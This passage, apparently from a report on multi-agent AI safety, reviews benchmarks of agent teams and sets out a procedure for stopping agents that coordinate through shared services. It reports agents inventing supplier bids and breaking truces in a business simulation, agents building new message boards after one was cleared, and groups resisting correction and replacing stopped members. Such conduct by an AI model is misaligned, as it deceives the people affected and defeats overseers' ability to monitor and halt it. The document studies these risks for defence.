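On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Five agents were 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens, and ten agents were only 5.9 times as fast. On 166 ProgramBench tasks, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent took. The teams used more tokens to gain this speed. Anthropic ran these tests on a pre-release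 version without its safety filters and calculated the times from token counts, so the results are useful for comparing the arrangements but not as exact scores.

These tests measure what teams of agents can do, but not whether they stay within their limits. Anderson calls them basic and writes that the only other multi-agent evaluation in system cards is Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives some evidence about conduct from the related Vending-Bench simulation, where Opus 5 set a record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. But a business contest is weak evidence of whether agents with separate tasks would start to cooperate through a package repository.

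Tests of single agents can also underestimate what a group can do. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory but no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar problems, a team of any given size did as well as four times as many independent agents, and teams reliably solved a task that no single agent could solve. In another test, four agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits, compared with 2,461 bytes for the best human solution. Independent agents sometimes did better when computing power was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. If a company finds that separate agents lack a dangerous ability, it still can't assume that a group with a shared directory lacks it.

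A small test can also miss rare behavior that is likely to appear in a large deployment. Suppose one agent in a thousand would leave a note for others, and one note is enough to start a group. A test with five agents has a 0.5% chance of including such an agent, while a deployment of 1,200 has a 70% chance. A useful safety test would therefore run many agents with the same services as in real use, include some impossible tasks, and count how many agents join after the first message appears. This would be expensive, but the company could use cheaper models for most of the runs if they behave similarly.

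The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026 after a workshop with the Brookings Institution, makes proposals in five areas:

- standard IDs for agents and registers of models, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible
- tests of how agents behave with other systems, including conflict, collusion and hostile influence
- continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents
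- ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures
- liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour

These are areas for action rather than tested designs. A company can do much of the testing and monitoring on its own agents right away, but common IDs and incident reports will help only if many companies adopt them.

### How to stop a group

Stopping one agent in a group may achieve little. In the Hugging Face case, other coordinators took over from the most prominent organiser. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each member accepts it.

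Stopping only the known members isn't safe either. Suppose 1,200 of 20,000 agents have joined a message board, and the monitor correctly identifies 95% of them. That leaves 60 running, more than the 53 that were active on OpenAI's board after its first three hours. The owner should therefore pause every agent that could reach the common service and identify the uninvolved ones later. If the sandboxes can save their state, the paused agents lose some time but no work.

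1. Block all the agents' access to the common services at once, so that they can't exchange anything more.
2. Pause every agent that could reach those services, along with its sub-agents and scheduled jobs. The command has to come from outside the sandboxes, and the owner should check the machines themselves to see that everything has stopped.
3. Withdraw all the credentials that the agents held or found.
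4. Copy the services' contents and logs as evidence.
5. Clear the services and remove the permission that made the exchange possible.
6. Restart a few agents and watch them before restarting the rest.

The fifth step is easy to leave incomplete. After OpenAI cleared its agents' message board, the agents could still write to the repository and soon built another board. Anderson also worries, more speculatively, that incomplete clean-ups leave behind the groups that are most persistent and hardest to notice.

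The lead agent in Anthropic's tests could create and delete sub-agents and check whether each was working. This helps it manage a task but can't replace an outside control, because the lead agent may itself be contributing to a problem.

Somebody also has to decide when to stop a run. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the message board in June and advised that the run could continue. This decision would have depended less on one judgement if there had been a rule set in advance, for example that all agents pause if more than five write to a service they should only read. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall too fast. A limit that is too low will cause frequent false alarms, and the owner may then switch the rule off, so it makes sense to test it on old logs first.

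All of this assumes that one owner controls every agent. If the shop's agents have been exchanging messages with other companies' agents on a public website, the developer can pause only the shop's agents. The others will continue until their owners or the website's operator intervene.
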